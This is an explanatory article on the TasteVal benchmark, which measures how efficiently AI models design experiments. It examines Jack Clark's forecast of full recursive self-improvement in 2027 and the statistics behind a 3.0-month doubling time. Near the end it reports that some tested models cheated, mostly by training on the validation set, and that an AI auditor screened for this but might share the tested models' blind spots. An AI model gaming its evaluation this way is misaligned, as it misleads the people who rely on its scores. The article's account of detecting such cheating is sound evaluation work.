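# The three-month doubling of AI research taste on the TasteVal benchmark

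## Jack Clark's claim and what research taste means

TasteVal is a benchmark that measures how well an AI model chooses experiments and learns from their results. P-Zero Research published it in October 2026. Its eight tasks are small problems from AI development, such as training a language model, and human experts worked on the same problems with the same computing for comparison. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) found that the best models' "compute multiplier", a measure of how little computing they need to match the experts, had doubled about every 3.0 months since December 2025. The quality of the models' final results grew much more slowly, doubling every 14.6 months. The models did not have to decide which problem to work on, because each task specifies one.

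On October 12, 2026, Jack Clark drew a forecast from the 3.0-month figure. Clark co-founded Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and writes Import AI, a newsletter on AI research. In *Import AI 476*, Clark (2026) quoted P-Zero's finding that "the experimental research taste of frontier models has doubled every 3.0 months". Frontier models are those that were among the most capable available when they came out. He also quoted the result for the best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, which beat the experts with a compute multiplier of 2.30 at about a thirtieth of their average cost per attempt. He concluded, "I now think it's more likely we'll see full RSI become possible in 2027", and added that he had previously thought 2028 more likely.

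RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, which in turn build better ones. "Full" means that people are no longer involved. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic uses the term for an AI system that can design and develop its successor entirely by itself, and says that AI has not reached this point and may never do so.

In May, Clark put the chance that a frontier model could train its own successor without human involvement at 30% for 2027 and 60% or more by the end of 2028 (*Import AI 455*). He described the same event to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) as someone telling an AI system "Make a better version of yourself" and the system doing it.

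In May, Clark gave 2028 alone a probability of at least 30%, about the same as the whole period up to the end of 2027. The two years were already close, so a modest change in his estimate would put 2027 ahead. He gave no new percentages in October, so the size of the change is unknown.

Clark's reservation in May was about creativity. He thought AI research needed some of it, along with "heterodox insights", and that AI systems had not yet shown this in any major way. He had far fewer doubts about AI's engineering ability. On CORE-Bench, where a model has to get the code behind a published paper running and answer questions about its output, the best score rose from about 21.5% in September 2024 to 95.5% in December 2025. On MLE-bench, a set of 75 machine learning competitions, it rose from 16.9% to 64.4% in sixteen months. Clark concluded from results like these that AI could already automate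 much of AI engineering, and perhaps all of it. He left open how much of AI research it could automate.

There was little evidence at that point that AI could be creative. Mathematicians had tried a Gemini model on around 700 problems posed by Paul Erdős and got 13 solutions, of which they thought one was interesting. Clark argued that even an uncreative AI could improve itself, though more slowly, because most progress in AI comes from making a working system bigger, seeing what breaks and fixing it.

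By October Clark thought the creativity gap was closing, because AI systems had produced a run of creative-seeming results in mathematics since the May essay and benchmarks like TasteVal showed them improving at AI research too. Five days later, in a lecture at the IMF meeting in Bangkok, reprinted in *Import AI 477* (Clark, 2026), he called creativity one of the last frontiers of AI capability. He argued that an AI able to do creative work in science should be able to do it in AI research as well. TasteVal is therefore only part of the evidence for his forecast, though it is the part with a growth rate.

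### Who made the test

Oliver Jaffe and Dane Sherburn led the work at P-Zero Research. Both had co-authored MLE-bench, the competition benchmark that Clark relied on in May. The philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving paid for TasteVal. Three forecasters from the AI Futures Project, Eli Lifland, Daniel Kokotajlo and Brendan Halstead, supported its design.

The forecasters' involvement makes sense because their model of AI progress depends heavily on how fast research taste improves. Jaffe and Sherburn note that forecasts had until now taken such numbers from expert judgment. TasteVal was meant to supply a measurement in units that a forecast can use directly. The forecasters' involvement also means that some of the people with the most use for the number contributed to the benchmark that produces it.

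Clark, too, has a stake in the results. A model from his company, Anthropic, ranks first on the test, and another, Claude Opus 4.8, writes and runs the experiment code for every participant, human or AI. However, Anthropic is not listed among the test's authors or funders, and Clark is open about his position. He introduced the Bangkok lecture by describing himself as both a narrator of what is happening in AI and one of the people making it happen.

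### Two researchers with the same chip

Jaffe and Sherburn define research taste as the ability to pick problems worth solving, design experiments and interpret their results. TasteVal measures only experimental taste, which is the ability to design experiments and interpret their results once someone else has picked the problem.

Jaffe and Sherburn keep the eight TasteVal tasks secret so that no model can train on them, but they published an unused ninth task as an example. The task is to select 500 million tokens of training text (a token is a word or a piece of one) from about 5 billion tokens of raw web pages in nine languages. A fixed program then trains a small language model on the selection. The score is that model's average error in predicting new text, with the nine languages weighted equally.

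Suppose two researchers attempt this task, each with 40 hours on a single Nvidia H100, a chip widely used for AI work. The first selects text in the same proportions as the pool and spends most of the 40 hours adjusting the learning rate, which controls how much the model changes at each step of training. This researcher learns only a little from each run.

The second starts with one run that gives each language an equal share, about 55.5 million tokens, then looks at the nine errors separately. The pool has only 12 million tokens of Zulu, so the Zulu text has to repeat more than four times to fill its share. One more run would do much to show whether the repetition helps or whether a smaller share of Zulu would work just as well and leave room for other languages. The result would also bear on Basque and Turkish, which are scarce in the pool too.

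If the second researcher needs 20 hours to reach a score that takes the first 40, the second has twice the experimental taste by TasteVal's definition. Both had the same chip and allowance of hours, and both could have had the same programmer.

Jaffe and Sherburn want to measure taste separately from *implementation*, by which they mean writing code, debugging it and running experiments. Most tests of AI research measure the two together, so a model that programs very well can score highly by trying many ideas, even if it has little sense of which are worth trying. In TasteVal, the model or person being tested, called the Researcher, describes experiments in words but may not write or run the code for them. The same AI agent, called the Coder, does that for every Researcher.

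*TastyBench* (Mahajan et al., 2025) frames research taste as whether a model can tell if an approach will succeed before anyone has tried it. A researcher who can tell does not need to run the experiment and can use the time for one whose outcome is uncertain.

### Why taste matters when experiments cost a lot

Research taste matters in AI development because laboratories don't have enough chips to run every experiment and keep the best results. Coding agents have made it easy to turn an idea into a program, but better coding doesn't add chips to run it on. The more ideas a laboratory can implement, the more its progress depends on which ones it chooses to run.

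A model from the startup Mirendil gives some sense of how costs now divide between computing and labour. Clark reported in a later issue of the newsletter that one researcher built it in 3.5 months, with AI doing much of the work. Mirendil said the computing, including the small experiments along the way, cost less than $10 million, but did not say how much less. If the figure was anywhere near that limit, the computing cost far more than the researcher's pay for those months.

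This is also why Jaffe and Sherburn express taste in units of computing. By their definition, doubling a Researcher's experimental taste has the same effect as doubling the computing available for experiments. A laboratory that cannot get more chips could in principle get the same benefit from a model with better judgment. This matters for forecasting recursive self-improvement because AI progress could then speed up without new hardware.

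TasteVal's experiments are very cheap by comparison. Forty hours on an H100 cost about $100 at the $2.50 an hour that Jaffe and Sherburn assume. They acknowledge that frontier research runs at a much larger scale, with many experiments at once, and that good judgment on one chip may not fully carry over to it.

They also say plainly that TasteVal does not measure how well models pick problems. If models are improving more slowly at this than at designing experiments, then research taste as a whole is growing more slowly than the TasteVal trend, and forecasts that apply the trend to all of it predict progress that is too fast. This matters for Clark's argument because the "heterodox insights" he found lacking in May often consist of seeing that a neglected problem is worth working on, which a test that supplies the problem cannot detect.

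### What doubled, and how fast that is

The heading of Clark's October item was about AI systems "having good research taste", and he quoted the claim that experimental research taste has doubled. Both refer to the compute multiplier, which is the computing the expert baseline (the best human attempt on each task) needs to reach a given score, divided by the computing the model needs to reach it. A multiplier of 2 means that the model reached the score with half the computing.

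Clark's item omits the performance multiplier, the other measure that Jaffe and Sherburn took from the same runs. It compares the final results of model and expert, regardless of how much computing either used. They found no acceleration in this measure in December 2025 that they could distinguish from chance, and they report the contrast in their paper's abstract. The quality of the models' research results is not doubling every three months, though a reader who knows only the 3.0-month figure could easily suppose that it is.

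A doubling time is the time a steadily growing quantity takes to double. The growth factor over a year is 2 raised to the power of 12 divided by the doubling time in months. A doubling time of 3.0 months therefore gives four doublings, or 16-fold growth, in a year, while one of 14 months gives about 1.8-fold growth.

| Measure | Period | Doubling time in months (95% interval) | Growth per year (95% interval) |
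|---|---|---|---|
| Compute multiplier | 2023 to December 2025 | 14.0 (6.6 to 54) | 1.8-fold (1.2 to 3.5) |
| Compute multiplier | since December 2025 | 3.0 (1.7 to 5.0) | 16-fold (5.3 to 130) |
| Performance multiplier | 2023 to 2026 | 14.6 (8.4 to 29.8) | 1.8-fold (1.3 to 2.7) |

Jaffe and Sherburn calculated the intervals by repeating their analysis with randomly redrawn tasks and runs; 95% of the results fell inside them. The interval around the recent trend corresponds to yearly growth of about fivefold to about 130-fold. It looks fairly narrow in months, but a small change in a short doubling time compounds quickly. Even the slow end is faster than the best estimate for the earlier years, but the two ends would lead to very different forecasts.

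The 16-fold figure is also an extrapolation, since the fast period had lasted ten months at most when Clark wrote. That period begins with OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which was released on December 11, 2025 and has a compute multiplier of 0.28. It ends with Opus 5.5, whose multiplier of 2.30 is about eight times as high, or three doublings. The performance multiplier rose from 0.70 to 1.14 over the same period, which is less than one doubling.

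## How experiments are turned into a compute multiplier

The compute multiplier and the performance multiplier come from the same runs. A run is one attempt at one task by one Researcher. Each experiment can produce a submission, which is a finished solution such as a trained model, and the Coder scores it on a validation set and a test set. The Researcher sees the validation score and uses it to judge progress, but doesn't see the test score. The result of the run is the test score of the submission the Researcher marks as official, or of the submission with the best validation score if the Researcher marks none.

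Jaffe and Sherburn plot a curve of score against compute used for each run. The curve's value at any hour is the test score of the submission with the best validation score so far. Once the Researcher has produced the submission it will later mark as official, the curve stays at that submission's test score. They rescale the scores so that 0 is the score of the naive baseline, a deliberately weak solution to each task, and 1 is the expert baseline's final score.

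Each run has a budget of 40 H100 hours, where an H100 hour is one hour of work by a single H100 chip. Only time when the chip is busy running experiments or scoring submissions counts towards the budget. A Researcher can think and read without using it up, within a separate limit of 120 hours of ordinary time. The computing that an AI Researcher needs for its own thinking doesn't count either. An average run by Opus 5.5 cost $282, of which only about $100 was for the H100 and the rest was for the AI models, including the Coder. So the compute multiplier measures how much a Researcher gets out of its experiments, but leaves out the cost of running the Researcher itself.

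### Comparing two runs

The compute multiplier compares the computing that the expert baseline and the model need to reach the same score. If *s* is that score and *C*(*s*) is the number of hours a run needs to reach it, then

$$\text{compute multiplier} = \frac{C_{\text{expert}}(s)}{C_{\text{model}}(s)}$$

Two runs rarely end at the same score, so Jaffe and Sherburn set *s* to the lower of the two final scores, which both runs reached. They count the hours the higher-scoring run took to first reach *s*, and the full 40-hour budget for the lower-scoring run.

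Suppose the expert ends at 1.00 after 40 hours, and the model passes 1.00 at hour 20 on its way to a better result. The expert's run ended lower, so the two runs are compared at 1.00. The multiplier is 40/20 = 2.

Now suppose the model ends at 0.80, a score the expert reached at hour 10. The multiplier is the expert's 10 hours divided by the model's full 40-hour budget, or 0.25. OpenAI's o1, an early reasoning model, has a multiplier of 0.07, which means the experts needed about 7% of o1's budget, a little under three hours, to match its final score.

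A model that finishes below the expert is counted as using all 40 hours, even if it reached its final score at hour 6. This makes some sense, since the model gained nothing from the last 34 hours. But the same rule applies to the expert, so the multiplier jumps when the model's final score passes the expert's. If the expert reached 1.00 at hour 30 and then stalled, a model that finished just below 1.00 would get about 30/40, or 0.75. A model that also reached 1.00 at hour 30 but finished just above it would get 40/30, or 1.33. The two models would be almost equally good, so a single run that ends close to the expert's level is not very informative.

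### Averaging over runs and tasks

Each model attempts each task six times. Jaffe and Sherburn combine the results with a geometric mean (the *n*th root of the product of *n* numbers), first over the runs on a task and then over the tasks.

The geometric mean is the right kind of average for ratios. If a model is four times as efficient as the expert on one task and a quarter as efficient on another, the geometric mean of 4 and 0.25 is 1, so the two are even overall. An ordinary average would give 2.1 and make the model look about twice as efficient as the expert. If the expert's efficiency were divided by the model's instead, the ordinary average would still be 2.1, but the expert would look about twice as efficient as the model.

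The choice matters because a model's multipliers on different tasks often differ by orders of magnitude. For the same reason, most of the uncertainty in a model's overall figure comes from which eight tasks are in the benchmark, and much less from luck in individual runs.

The model's figure is an average over its runs, while the expert baseline is the best expert result. Twenty-four people took part, with at least two on every task. A multiplier of 1 therefore means that the model is, on average, as efficient as the best of several human attempts, which is a higher standard than matching a typical expert.

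### The performance multiplier

For each run, the performance multiplier starts from the rescaled final score:

$$s_{t,i} = \frac{y_{t,i} - y_t^{\text{naive}}}{y_t^{\text{expert}} - y_t^{\text{naive}}}$$

*y* with subscripts *t* and *i* is the test score of the official submission in run *i* on task *t*. The other two terms are the scores of the naive baseline and the expert baseline on that task. The formula also works where a lower score is better, as in the task of selecting text in nine languages. If the naive baseline's error on that task were 5.0, the expert baseline's 4.0 and the model's 3.9, the model's rescaled score would be (3.9 − 5.0)/(4.0 − 5.0) = 1.1.

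Jaffe and Sherburn count any run that did worse than the naive baseline as 0, and then take the ordinary average of the model's runs on each task. If *a* with the subscript *t* is that average on task *t*, then

$$v_t = \max(a_t,\ \varepsilon), \qquad m = \sqrt[T]{v_1 \times v_2 \times \cdots \times v_T}$$

Here *vₜ* is the model's result on task *t*, *T* is the number of tasks it attempted, normally eight, and *m* is its performance multiplier. The result on each task is the arithmetic mean of its runs, so a single failed run lowers it but doesn't reduce it to zero.

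The average across tasks is a geometric mean, so a zero on one task would make the whole average zero, however well the model did on the others. The constant ε, set at 0.01, prevents this when none of a model's runs on a task beat the naive baseline.

The value of ε substantially affects the scores of weak models. A model that matched the experts on seven tasks and failed completely on the eighth would score 0.56 (the eighth root of 0.01) with ε at 0.01, but 0.42 with ε at 0.001. The task itself provides no basis for choosing between these values. The choice doesn't affect a model that clearly beats the naive baseline on every task.

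### Why the two measures grow at different rates

Progress on most tasks slows as the easy gains run out. Suppose an expert reaches 0.80 after 10 hours, 0.95 after 20 and 1.00 after 40. These invented numbers illustrate how the two measures change as models improve.

| Model's run | Final score | Compute multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| Ends at 0.80 | 0.80 | 10/40 = 0.25 |
| Ends at 0.95 | 0.95 | 20/40 = 0.5 |
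| Reaches 1.00 at hour 40 | 1.00 | 40/40 = 1 |
| Reaches 1.00 at hour 20 and ends at 1.05 | 1.05 | 40/20 = 2 |

From the top row to the bottom, the final score rises about 1.3-fold, while the compute multiplier rises 8-fold. The expert needed four times as much compute to get from 0.80 to 1.00, so even this small improvement in a model's score is equivalent to a large increase in compute.

The improvement in score needed to double the compute multiplier also changes along the curve. A 19% improvement, from 0.80 to 0.95, doubles the multiplier from 0.25 to 0.5, and a further 5% improvement, from 0.95 to 1.00, doubles it again to 1. If the final scores of successive models rose by a steady 1% a month, the first doubling would take about 17 months and the second only about five, so the multiplier would grow faster even though the scores kept improving at the same rate.

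On TasteVal, the performance multiplier rose 1.6-fold from OpenAI's o3 to GPT-5.2 (0.43 to 0.70), and 1.6-fold again from GPT-5.2 to Opus 5.5 (0.70 to 1.14). Over the same two steps, the compute multiplier rose 3.5-fold and then 8.2-fold. The figures for single models are uncertain, but a flattening expert curve would produce this pattern. Part of the acceleration since December 2025 could therefore come from models reaching the flat part of the experts' curves, where a small gain in performance corresponds to a large increase in compute.

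To test how much the results depend on the budget, Jaffe and Sherburn cut every run short at various points from 5 hours upwards and recalculated the results. The ranking of the models hardly changed, and Opus 5.5's compute multiplier stayed between 2.0 and 2.4 for every budget of 10 hours or more. But as the budget shrank, the recent doubling time of the compute multiplier got longer, while the doubling time of the performance multiplier fell from 14.6 months with 40 hours to 10.5 months with 5.

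The two measures move closer together on short budgets. We would expect this if the flattening of the expert's curve causes the gap between them, because that curve is still steep early in a run. But the evidence is weak. Nearly all of these doubling times lie within the 95% intervals of the 40-hour estimates, so the shifts could be noise.

Flattening in the experts' curves would not invalidate the faster trend as a measure of computing saved, since a laboratory whose own experiments bring diminishing returns would also value a small improvement that would otherwise take a lot of computing. But the rate would then depend on the shape of those curves on eight small tasks, and nobody knows whether the curve for research at a large laboratory flattens at the same point.

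### Chaining three references

Comparison with the experts works well only for models near the experts' level. Suppose the experts' first submission on a task came at hour 1 and scored 0.40. A model that ends at 0.35 and a much worse one that ends at 0.05 would both get a multiplier of 1/40, or 0.025, because both finish below anything the experts produced. A similar problem affects models well above the experts' level. In the last row of the table, the model gets a multiplier of 2 for reaching 1.00 at hour 20, and would get the same multiplier if it went on to end at 1.50.

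Jaffe and Sherburn therefore use GPT-4, the experts and Opus 5.0 as references, and compare each model with the one closest to it in release date. The experts have no release date, so Jaffe and Sherburn assign them that of Opus 4.8, which is May 28, 2026 according to Anthropic's *Claude Opus 4.8* (2026). This is reasonable because Opus 4.8's multiplier, 0.84, is close to the experts' level. The boundary between GPT-4 and the experts falls around December 2024, so GPT-5.2 is compared with the experts. The newest models, including Opus 5.5, are compared with Opus 5.0.

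Each reference combines the best parts of several runs. If one expert was the first to reach 0.80 and another was the first to reach 1.00, the reference uses the faster expert's run at each level.

To put every model on the experts' scale, Jaffe and Sherburn need to know how efficient the references are relative to each other. They work this out from models that can be measured against two neighbouring references, which they define as having an overall multiplier between 0.05 and 3.0 against each.

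Suppose such a model has a multiplier of 0.9 against the experts and 0.6 against Opus 5.0. Then Opus 5.0 is 0.9/0.6 = 1.5 times as efficient as the experts. If another model's multipliers are 0.5 and 0.25, the same calculation gives 2. The geometric mean of the two estimates is 1.73. A newer model with a multiplier of 1.2 against Opus 5.0 then has a multiplier of 1.2 × 1.73, or about 2.1, against the experts.

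The link between GPT-4 and the experts works the same way but is based on less evidence. GPT-4's multiplier of 0.03 suggests that the experts are tens of times as efficient as GPT-4, so only models in a narrow band, not too far above GPT-4 or below the experts, qualify for both comparisons. This limitation affects the slow early part of the trend more than the recent part, which begins with GPT-5.2.

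The method assumes that the ratio between two references is the same at every score, because each linking model provides an estimate only at the score where it finished. The ratio does vary between tasks, by up to ninefold. For example, Opus 5.0 might be half as efficient as the experts on one task and 4.5 times as efficient on another.

Jaffe and Sherburn allow for this by estimating the ratio separately for each task. This should make little difference to the final figure for a model that attempted all eight tasks, since the geometric mean over the tasks is the same whether each task's result is multiplied by its own ratio or by the geometric mean of the ratios. It matters more for Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1, another recent Anthropic model, because both refused one of the tasks.

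The recent trend combines multipliers measured against different references. GPT-5.2's multiplier of 0.28 comes from a direct comparison with the experts, while Opus 5.5's 2.30 depends on the ratio between Opus 5.0 and the experts. If that ratio were too high, all the newest models would look too efficient and the growth too fast. Jaffe and Sherburn tested this by comparing every model directly with the experts, and also by widening and narrowing the 0.05–3.0 range. The median estimate of the recent doubling time stayed between 2.5 and 3.0 months in every test, so the indirect comparison does not explain the fast growth.

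### Why the unit is computing

Research taste was described as a multiplier on compute before TasteVal. *LLMs don't have superhuman research taste*, a post about TastyBench, calls it a "compute efficiency multiplier" because a model that picks the right experiment gets more insight from less compute. Jaffe and Sherburn wanted a unit that forecasters could use. They also wanted a scale that they could extend by adding another reference, and on which old scores wouldn't change when new models came out. They considered two existing kinds of measure and rejected both.

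One alternative was a time horizon of the kind used by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. It measures how long a task can be, in skilled human working time, for a model to complete it with a given probability. This requires tasks with a definite end, which TasteVal's tasks lack because the error can nearly always be reduced a little further. A time horizon also ignores how much computing a model used to finish, and it needs human results for tasks all along the scale, whereas TasteVal needs them at only one level.

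The other was a latent-ability score, which treats ability as a hidden quantity and infers it from test results. The usual method is item response theory. *Methodology*, by the research organisation Epoch AI, explains that it comes from educational testing, where it is used to compare students who took different exams. Epoch AI uses it for the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single scale of general AI capability. The calculation uses many models' results on many benchmarks to estimate each model's capability and each benchmark's difficulty.

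These estimates all depend on each other, so a new result can change the score of a model that nobody has retested, as Epoch AI's *FAQ* acknowledges. The scale also has no natural unit, so a forecaster cannot tell from a five-point difference how much compute a laboratory would save.

Adding a new model to TasteVal can slightly shift the older scores, because a model that falls within the range for two references supplies another estimate of the ratio used to link them. The multipliers also depend on the tasks, the 40-hour budget, the Coder and the skill of the experts. Jaffe and Sherburn say that changing any of these could change the doubling time as well as the individual multipliers.

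### Half the time or half the chips

Compute in TasteVal is *serial*, meaning each run has one chip and does one experiment at a time. A multiplier of 2 means that the model reaches the same score in half the time on the same hardware, not that it could do so in the same time on half the hardware.

More time lets a researcher learn from more rounds of results, whereas more chips only increase the number of experiments in each round. Opus 5.5 proposed about 24 experiments in an average run and could use each result to design the next experiment. A cluster of 24 chips could run 24 experiments at once for the same total H100 hours, but the researcher would have to choose all of them before seeing any results.

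The multiplier is serial, meaning that it measures extra running time rather than extra chips. This matters for forecasts because large laboratories run many experiments in parallel and tend to think of compute as a number of chips. Jaffe and Sherburn think a parallel multiplier would probably grow faster, which would be true if extra chips are a poor substitute for extra time. Suppose a laboratory needed four times the chips to get the same benefit as twice the time. A serial multiplier of 2 would then equal a parallel multiplier of 4, and a serial multiplier of 4 would equal a parallel multiplier of 16. The parallel multiplier would double in half the time, about every 1.5 months at the recent rate. TasteVal has no runs on more than one chip, so it cannot show how large the difference is.

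## The models in the trend and the fitted doubling time

Jaffe and Sherburn tested 20 models and fitted the trend to 17 of them, all of which were frontier models when they came out. They dated each model to the day its developer first made it generally available.

| Model | Developer | Release date | Compute multiplier (95% interval) | Performance multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | OpenAI | June 13, 2023 | 0.03 (0.01 to 0.08) | 0.22 |
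| GPT-4o | OpenAI | May 13, 2024 | 0.06 (0.02 to 0.23) | 0.29 |
| o1 | OpenAI | December 5, 2024 | 0.07 (0.03 to 0.14) | 0.22 |
| o3 | OpenAI | April 16, 2025 | 0.08 (0.04 to 0.16) | 0.43 |
| GPT-5 | OpenAI | August 7, 2025 | 0.12 (0.06 to 0.21) | 0.53 |
| Opus 4.5 | Anthropic | November 24, 2025 | 0.12 (0.05 to 0.24) | 0.37 |
| GPT-5.2 | OpenAI | December 11, 2025 | 0.28 (0.16 to 0.54) | 0.70 |
| Opus 4.6 | Anthropic | February 5, 2026 | 0.40 (0.24 to 0.85) | 0.78 |
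| GPT-5.4 | OpenAI | March 5, 2026 | 0.21 (0.12 to 0.37) | 0.60 |
| Opus 4.7 | Anthropic | by April 17, 2026 | 0.50 (0.27 to 0.95) | 0.75 |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | April 23, 2026 | 0.47 (0.24 to 1.11) | 0.84 |
| Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | May 28, 2026 | 0.84 (0.45 to 1.78) | 1.01 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | July 9, 2026 | 0.59 (0.31 to 1.09) | 0.92 |
| Opus 5.0 | Anthropic | July 24, 2026 | 1.29 (0.69 to 2.33) | 1.11 |
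| Fable 5.1 | Anthropic | September 1, 2026 | 1.72 (0.75 to 3.70) | 1.09 |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | September 3, 2026 | 1.60 (0.77 to 3.02) | 1.13 |
| Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | September 22, 2026 | 2.30 (1.15 to 4.37) | 1.14 |

The dates for Opus 5.0 and GPT-5.6 Sol come from launch notices by Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI (2026). The date for GPT-6 Astra comes from *gpt-6-astra is live in both the default and svip groups* (2026), a notice from APIYI, which resells access to AI models.

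The fit excludes three models from Chinese developers: Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 (0.09) and Kimi K3 (0.45), and Z.ai's GLM 5.3 (0.59). Jaffe and Sherburn don't count them as frontier models, although GLM 5.3 has the same compute multiplier as GPT-5.6 Sol.

Of the 17 fitted models, ten are from OpenAI, seven are from Anthropic, and none are from Google. The first Anthropic model in the series is Opus 4.5, from November 2025, so the slow early trend is based almost entirely on OpenAI's models. Six of the eleven models since December 2025 are Anthropic's.

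The trend describes how leading models improved overall, and a model can be in the fit without setting a record on TasteVal. OpenAI's GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra each scored lower than a model that was already out. GPT-5.4 is the clearest case. Its multiplier of 0.21 is lower than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.2, and about half that of Opus 4.6, which was a month older. The intervals for GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.2 overlap a good deal, so GPT-5.4 may not really have been worse than its predecessor.

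### One line or two

Steady exponential growth becomes a straight line when the vertical axis shows logarithms. If *M* is the compute multiplier and *t* is the release date in months, the line is

$$\log_2 M = a + b\,t$$

The slope *b* is the number of doublings per month, so the doubling time is 1/*b* months. Jaffe and Sherburn choose the line that minimizes the sum of the squared vertical distances from the points.

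A single line through all 17 models has an R-squared of 0.82, meaning that it accounts for 82% of the variation in the logarithms. But the models at both ends are above the line and those in the middle are below it, as they would be if growth had been slow and then become fast. A single line fitted to the figures in the table would put GPT-4 at about 0.013, Opus 4.5 at 0.33 and Opus 5.5 at just under 1, while their actual multipliers are 0.03, 0.12 and 2.30.

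To look for a change in the trend, Jaffe and Sherburn use a Chow scan. They go through the release dates one at a time, leaving at least three models on each side. At each date they fit one line to the earlier models and another to the later ones, then compare the pair with the single line. The comparison uses the F-statistic

$$F = \frac{(R_1 - R_2)/2}{R_2/(n-4)}$$

where *R*₁ is the sum of squared misses for the single line, *R*₂ is the sum for the two lines together, and *n* is the number of models, here 17. Two lines always fit at least as well as one, because they have four adjustable numbers instead of two. *F* is large only if the improvement is much more than the extra freedom would normally buy.

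*F* peaks at 26.5 on December 11, 2025, the release date of GPT-5.2. The two lines have an R-squared of 0.96, so the unexplained variation falls from 18% to 4%.

Searching many dates for the highest *F* makes a high value more likely by chance, and standard tables for *F* don't allow for this. Jaffe and Sherburn therefore built 3,000 artificial series with no break. Each followed the single line, with residuals drawn at random from those in the real data. They ran the whole scan on every series, and fewer than one in a thousand produced a peak *F* as high as 26.5.

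The slopes of the two lines give doubling times of 14.0 months before the break and 3.0 months since. The 95% intervals for the two doubling times don't overlap, which is good evidence that growth on these tasks sped up. If the earlier trend had continued, a frontier model released in late September 2026 would have had a multiplier of about 0.2.

The scan compares one straight line with two, so it is much better evidence of a speed-up than of a sudden change in December 2025. A smooth curve that steadily steepened would produce the same pattern of errors around a single line. This matters for extrapolation because growth on such a curve would already be faster than the average since December and would keep accelerating.

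The early doubling time is much less certain than the recent one. It comes from six models spread over 29 months, and GPT-4, far out at one end, strongly influences the slope. Halving GPT-4's multiplier would shorten the early doubling time to about 10 months, and doubling it would lengthen it to about 27. Both of these multipliers are within GPT-4's interval of 0.01 to 0.08.

GPT-4 and GPT-4o also worked under different conditions from the other models. They couldn't use tools reliably over a long run, so Jaffe and Sherburn limited them to writing the next experiment description. GPT-4 proposed about 85 experiments per run, and about 16 of those were rejected by an AI monitor that checks descriptions before the Coder sees them. GPT-4 marked an official submission in only 4% of its runs, while most later models did so in over 90%.

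### Checking the three months by hand

Release dates allow a rough check of the recent doubling time. Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026) date Opus 5.5 to September 22, 285 days (9.4 months) after GPT-5.2. The multiplier doubled slightly more than three times in that period, or about once every 3.1 months.

This calculation uses only two models, and the result depends on which two. Growth from GPT-5.4 to Opus 5.5 implies a shorter doubling time, 1.9 months, because GPT-5.4 came out later than GPT-5.2 and scored lower. Starting from Opus 4.5 gives 2.3 months, and starting from Opus 4.6 gives 3.0 months.

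Fitting a line to many models reduces this problem. The doubling times below come from ordinary straight-line fits to the rounded multipliers and release dates in the table of models. They are simple checks and don't come from Jaffe and Sherburn.

| Models in the fit | Doubling time (months) |
|---|---|
| All 17, with a single line | a little over 6 |
| The 11 from GPT-5.2 onwards | 3.0 |
| The 9 from GPT-5.4 onwards | 2.2 |
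| Anthropic's 6 since the break | 2.9 |
| OpenAI's 5 since the break | 3.4 |
| The 7 since the break that beat every earlier model | 3.1 |

The second row reproduces the published figure. The two single-company rows show that the shift from nearly all OpenAI models to mostly Anthropic models explains little of the acceleration, since OpenAI's own models have improved almost as fast as Anthropic's since December 2025. Including models that fell short of the record also makes little difference to the fit.

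The estimated doubling time depends heavily on whether the trend includes a break. A single line through the whole period (top row) gives a doubling time of a little over six months, or roughly fourfold growth in a year instead of 16-fold. However, that line fits the models since GPT-5.2 badly, and the scan gives good reason to reject it.

Jaffe and Sherburn ran GPT-5.2 at its "high" reasoning setting and every other reasoning model at its highest, which could have made the recent growth look slightly too fast. The setting can matter a lot. Opus 5.0's multiplier is 0.58 at its low setting and 1.29 at its maximum. GPT-5.2 is the first point on the recent line, so a score that is too low there makes the line steeper. If a higher setting had doubled its multiplier to 0.56, the same simple fit would give a doubling time of about 3.6 months, which is still fast. A gain that large seems unlikely,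 since GPT-5.4 scored only 0.21 with more reasoning effort.

Cheating could also make scores misleading. After each run, an AI auditor built on Opus 5.5 read the full record and looked for submissions that had earned their scores by forbidden means, most often by training on the validation set. Jaffe and Sherburn checked each flagged submission by hand and discarded those they confirmed as cheating. If this removed a run's official submission, they replaced it with the unflagged submission that had the best validation score. They found no cheating in the official submissions from Opus 5.5, Fable 5.1, GPT-6 Astra or Opus 5.0 at its maximum setting, and found it in no more than 8% of those from any model in the fit. Detected cheating therefore doesn't explain the high recent scores. However, an auditor built on one of the tested models might share that model's blind spots, and checking flagged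 submissions by hand can't reveal cheating that the auditor missed.

### Why the trend is more certain than the models

The intervals around individual models' estimates are wide. Opus 5.5's runs from 1.15 to 4.37, nearly a factor of four, and it is the only model in the fit whose whole interval is above 1, the experts' level. Fable 5.1, GPT-6 Astra and Opus 5.0 also have estimates above that level, but the true value for each could be below it.

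These intervals come from a bootstrap, which redraws the data at random, here at two levels. Jaffe and Sherburn first draw eight tasks from the benchmark's eight with replacement, so some tasks repeat and, on average, nearly three are left out. For each task drawn, they redraw each model's runs in the same way. They then recalculate all the multipliers, search again for the break and fit the lines. They repeat the whole procedure 1,000 times.

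Most of the spread comes from the first level, because a model's results vary widely between tasks. More runs would therefore do little to narrow the intervals, but more tasks would help. Halving this part of the uncertainty would take about 32 tasks, four times as many as now, and each would need its own human experts.

The doubling time is more certain than this suggests because every model faces the same tasks. Suppose the experts did poorly on one task, so that every model's multiplier there is four times its multiplier on an ordinary task. If a draw includes that task one more time and an ordinary task one fewer time, every model's overall multiplier rises by a factor of the eighth root of 4, or about 19%. This moves the whole trend line up but doesn't change the ratio between any two models, so the doubling time stays the same.

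For this reason, Jaffe and Sherburn say they are more confident in the trend than in any particular model's multiplier. The cancellation is only partial, because models have improved faster on some tasks than on others. A draw with more of the fast-improving tasks gives a shorter doubling time, which is one reason the interval still runs from 1.7 to 5.0 months.

The date of the break is uncertain too. It falls on the release of GPT-5.2 in 48% of the draws, on that of GPT-5.4 in another 20%, and on that of Opus 4.7 or Opus 4.5 in most of the rest. The published interval accounts for this uncertainty, and it narrows to between 2.3 and 4.8 months if the break is fixed at December 11.

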